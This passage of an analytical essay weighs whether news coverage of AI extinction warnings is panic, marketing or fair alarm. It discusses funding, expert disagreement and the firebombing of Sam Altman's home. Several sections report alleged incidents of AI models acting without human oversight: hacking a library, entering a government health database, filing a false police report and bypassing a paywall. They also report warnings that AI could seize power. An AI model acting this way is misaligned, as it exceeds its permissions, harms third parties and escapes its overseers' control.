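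Experiments give reason to expect some effect from coverage, but they can't show how much of the 19-point rise among liberals came from the news, which many Americans ignored or heard about from a friend.

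## Is the coverage scaremongering, marketing or a fair alarm?

Most of the AI insiders who warn of extinction seem to believe what they say. Their sincerity is only weak evidence that they are right, and it does not make the coverage of their warnings informative. People who argue about the coverage often confuse whether the insiders are sincere, whether they are right, and whether the coverage is informative. Some defend Coxon's honesty as if that proved the danger, or point to a silly headline as if that disproved it.

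Experts who disagree about whether the danger is real mostly differ in their predictions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They paired each pessimistic conclusion with optimistic ones from other speakers. On existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of pairs, compared with 37 percent on jobs. The speakers disagreed about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, but rarely about current facts.

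Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, so that a personal AI assistant would block manipulation by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. More accurate reporting on today's chatbots can't settle that dispute. One host chose the guests, and a single guest could supply several conclusions, so the tally isn't a poll of experts.

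### A panic with wealthy backers

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, calls the doomsday headlines of 2023 "mass hysteria". Writing in Freethink, she traces them to two overlapping movements. Rationality grew up around online forums such as LessWrong, whose members try to improve their reasoning. Effective altruism directs money where its members calculate it will do the most good. Reporters rarely mentioned the three donors she holds responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a former billionaire and convicted felon.

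The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. He too has an interest in the dispute, because he recently launched an AI super PAC.

Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is warning, what ideas shaped the warning and who pays for the speaker's work, but she doesn't ask them to denounce every claim. Those questions would help readers, since advocacy groups do pay for videos about extinction, but knowing who paid for a claim doesn't tell anyone whether it is false. She writes that the scenarios are "riddled with holes" but that by now "the validity of the claims hardly matters". Their validity matters a great deal to her own argument about panic, because a panic is a reaction out of proportion to the danger.

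The public's reaction before September 2026 doesn't look much like hysteria either. About 3 percent of English-language articles on AI up to late 2024 mentioned extinction, and only 6 percent of American voters put AI among their two most important issues in the spring of 2026. Weiss-Blatt herself wrote that the mood had shifted from threat towards opportunity after the first wave of warnings.

Private messages in which campaigners admitted to exaggerating would be much better evidence for her view, as would public concern that rose with their spending regardless of events. Hossenfelder's story of a scripted offer from a lobbying agency comes closest, but she is its only source. The publicity for Coxon's resignation looked organised, partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert nevertheless describes it as opportunistic coordination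 with the media rather than a mass political campaign.

One of Weiss-Blatt's own examples makes it harder to see the warnings as a sales pitch. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasted that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He said a DeepMind co-founder had been an early contributor to the site and that its ideas had influenced OpenAI's founding team. Weiss-Blatt finds this influence troubling, but if Habryka is right, some of these people were worried about AI before they had AI products to sell.

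### Warnings as advertising

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, is among the critics who think catastrophe talk serves the companies that build AI. If a product sounds powerful enough to end civilisation, buyers may assume it can easily handle ordinary work such as running a call centre. A government frightened of rogue machines may also write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

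Bareis and colleagues describe "strategic opportunism", in which influential people in Silicon Valley and a few controversial academics make alarming claims that win them attention, political power and venture capital. The researchers also borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. One of their examples fits badly. They say Marc Andreessen's ties to the US vice president helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but his venture capital firm and its founders are among the main donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns against limits on AI.

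OpenAI also fits the marketing theory poorly. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, publicly attacks the people who spread catastrophe talk, which he would have little reason to do if it were good for the company's business. Its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the company's interests may have changed as regulation became more likely.

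The theory fits Anthropic better, since it has spent $40 million on the campaign for safety rules. Super PACs on the other side say those rules would favour it over its rivals, according to The Inquirer. Its early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the donors Weiss-Blatt names. Yet a company that only wanted to advertise its strength would hardly want its head of alignment research to announce that it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. His warning was also consistent with the company's technical work, as he cited its own risk report when he said present models pose little danger. Anthropic would look much worse if it told the public its models might escape but told investors the risk was negligible. Candour can still help its business, because it presents itself as the careful AI company.

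If speakers give something up to issue a warning, that is some evidence that they believe it. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested two months later, and Hinton left Google. A chief executive who warns of extinction while raising money to build more powerful models makes no such sacrifice, so his warning is weaker evidence. Kokotajlo told The Inquirer that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" that many advocates are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Such advocates could help incumbents without intending to.

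The most direct evidence would be internal company documents, and a lawsuit might uncover some. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. If the case proceeds far enough, the nonprofits can ask the court to make the companies hand over emails and memos. These would support the marketing critique if they showed a plan to win customers by talking about extinction, and weaken it if they showed executives expressing the same fears in private.

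Sincere people can also be wrong for reasons other than money. Lambert, who works on AI outside the leading companies, writes that employees of those companies operate with "a religious energy" and that living among like-minded colleagues distorts anyone's understanding of technical progress. If so, Hubinger and the other Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon are less independent of one another than they appear, and their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

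### The case for alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the public has heard too little about the danger. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, more than two decades before ChatGPT. In one of his examples, which Weiss-Blatt retells, a very powerful AI given the harmless-sounding goal of making diamonds kills everyone, without hating anyone, because it uses the atoms in their bodies.

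Webb Wright (2026) reported in *'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* that two more researchers gave similar warnings on 14 September 2026. The OpenAI researcher's warning resembles Yudkowsky's example, in that people would die as a side effect of what machines were building. The other researcher, Bilal Chughtai, announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety, and wrote that time to prevent AI from killing everyone might be running out. Coxon had written the week before that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

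Yoshua Bengio's warnings also fit his other work. In 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Someone who warned only for publicity would have little reason to accept that job.

The best recent argument that the press under-reported the danger rests on incidents described in the nonprofits' complaint. The nonprofits allege that after the Hugging Face breach in July, AI companies investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other cases in which their models had acted without human intervention. They describe an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote counts. These are allegations by people who want to stop the companies' work,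 but they cite a news report for each of the four incidents.

If the allegations are accurate, companies don't reliably control the models they have. But bypassing a paywall is far from causing human extinction, and most insiders' explanation of how AI could get from one to the other depends on AI that improves itself. Lambert's own forecast, which he calls "lossy self-improvement", is that AI will become superhuman at tasks such as mathematics and programming but remain weak at others, and that decisions about people, money and computers will keep slowing the research down. Although he sets extinction aside, he takes attacks on critical infrastructure and AI-assisted biological disasters seriously, and he thinks it would be harmful to dismiss them because none has happened yet.

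He also concedes that many of the insiders he disagrees with predicted AI's progress better than he did, "again and again". Their record on capabilities is a reason to listen to them, but it doesn't cover predictions about what happens after machines surpass people. The Inquirer reported that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to humanity as a whole. This is compatible with surveys in which many researchers put the longer-term chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more.

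### A real risk, badly presented

Some critics want the coverage to continue, but in a different manner. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability, told The Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the field. Policymakers now see AI safety as something to either embrace or, like the Trump administration, push back against. She thinks this weakens policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

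Research on risk communication gives this position its best support. Headlines can mislead readers even when the article is correct, and Roniger's readers found her frightening article less credible than her hopeful one. Short items may do particularly badly. Koçak and colleagues found that even in interviews that can last for hours, 76 percent of the conclusions they extracted depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated, and speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. A clip that keeps the conclusion and cuts most of the remaining argument gives viewers very little to assess.

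Researchers could test whether a story informs people by asking its readers what happened, who made the claim, how confident the speaker was and what evidence there was. A frightening story would pass if its readers answered more accurately than people who had not read it. Most experiments on catastrophe messages have instead measured concern or support for policies, which don't show whether a message informed people, because becoming better informed could raise or lower either.

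Calm coverage can fail the same test, as OpenAI's title for its announcement of the Hugging Face breach did. A dry report about "model evaluation" may also reach nobody outside the field.

It is also unclear how much of the polarisation comes from dramatic presentation, since President Trump's reassurances and the super PACs' money could have contributed to the gap between liberals and conservatives. Activists are less divided than the public. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasted to The Inquirer that AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck fight for the same thing as Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders. All four had endorsed a declaration about keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable. A declaration about extinction alone might have attracted fewer signatures.

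### Anxiety, fatalism and lost trust

Many Americans say they are afraid of AI, but polls rarely show that extinction is the reason. According to Fortune (2026), Gallup found that about a third of respondents were angry about AI and nearly half were afraid. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski partly attributed this to the shrinking job market and said that the oldest members of Generation Z were the angriest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Americans' pessimism about AI generally comes from more immediate worries, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. Both articles appeared before the breach and Coxon's resignation, so extinction may account for more of the fear now.

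People who hear that everyone may die and that nobody has a plan could plausibly become fatalistic, which would fit Witte's model of fear appeals. But Roniger's frightening article raised support for a pause in AI development, which does not suggest resignation. Warnings that come with a remedy are probably less likely to cause fatalism than Coxon's most quoted sentence was on its own.

The effect on public trust may depend on whether the predictions come true. Coxon said that people who build AI fear a catastrophe "by the end of the decade", a date the public can check. If 2030 passes without a disaster, many people will conclude that the experts raised a false alarm, although one quiet decade is only slight evidence against a 10 percent forecast. Weiss-Blatt already accuses campaigners of moving the goalposts. A speaker who gives a date and omits the uncertainty risks making later warnings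 less credible.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious accusation against people who warn of extinction is that they inspire violence. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's two neighbouring houses in San Francisco, according to FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2026). The bottle set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about five o'clock, the same man allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him.

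The document is the main evidence of motive. In the first part, according to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. An affidavit like this only has to show probable cause for an arrest. The Justice Department reminds readers in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the defendant is presumed innocent.

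Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in the state case. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). After a hearing on 8 July, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet made a finding about his motive. Police had also looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

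Prosecution and defence agree that Moreno-Gama feared or hated AI, but they disagree about his intent and state of mind. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, cited his writings as evidence that he wanted to kill Altman for his work on AI. Ward said her client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI.

Some reporting went further than the prosecutors had. Federal prosecutor Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* left out the condition and reported that he was already treating it that way.

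Altman first pointed to a critical *New Yorker* profile of him. In a blog post, he called it "incendiary" and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*). The profile was about whether people can trust Altman, not extinction. He later said "incendiary" was a bad choice of word, according to The AI Daily Brief.

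Others blamed "doomers". In *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, the journalist Robert Wright (2026) collected several examples. Weiss-Blatt read posts by the suspect and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". Lehane said that when people put such dark ideas into the world, "they do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack the "logical outcome" of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about the book. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan also blamed the media for amplifying the ideology and called the suspect a member of PauseAI.

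PauseAI condemns the attack in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) and denies that the suspect had any role in the group. It says that he joined its public chat server about two years before the attack, posted 34 messages and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. PauseAI argues that a peaceful movement gives frightened people something lawful to do, and that the alternative is desperate individuals acting alone. That is plausible, but if the charges are true, finding a peaceful movement did not prevent this suspect from turning to violence.

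Robert Wright thinks writers bear no moral responsibility for violence they neither advocate nor mean to encourage, but that it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make it more likely. He applies the same reasoning to the industry, arguing that seeing rich men pay to block regulation may push an unstable person who believes AI will kill everyone closer to violence. He sees no reason to give that less weight than Yudkowsky's arguments.

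Critics who blame the warnings may be making either of two claims. One is that ideas about extinction led the attacker to target Altman, which the document strongly supports. The other is that he would have harmed nobody without those ideas, which is much harder to show because he had other models for violence. KRDO reported that before the attack he wrote to a podcast's hosts about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs". The phrase refers to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, a killing that had nothing to do with AI.

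Warnings that AI may cause extinction could lead to violence even though almost everyone who hears them remains peaceful. Suppose 50 million people have heard such a warning, and it raised each person's yearly chance of attacking an AI executive from one in a billion to one in 50 million. Expected attacks would rise from one every 20 years to one a year, though nearly all of the 50 million would still do nothing. These numbers are invented, and a single case can't show whether the real effect is that large or zero.

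A few days after the firebombing, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported "no clear trend of AI-related violence". By then, police had arrested two people over a second incident at Altman's home, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. A week before the firebombing, an armed attacker had targeted the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. If anger over data centres was the motive, that attack is evidence of hostility to the AI industry, and it would be a mistake to count it against people who warn of extinction.
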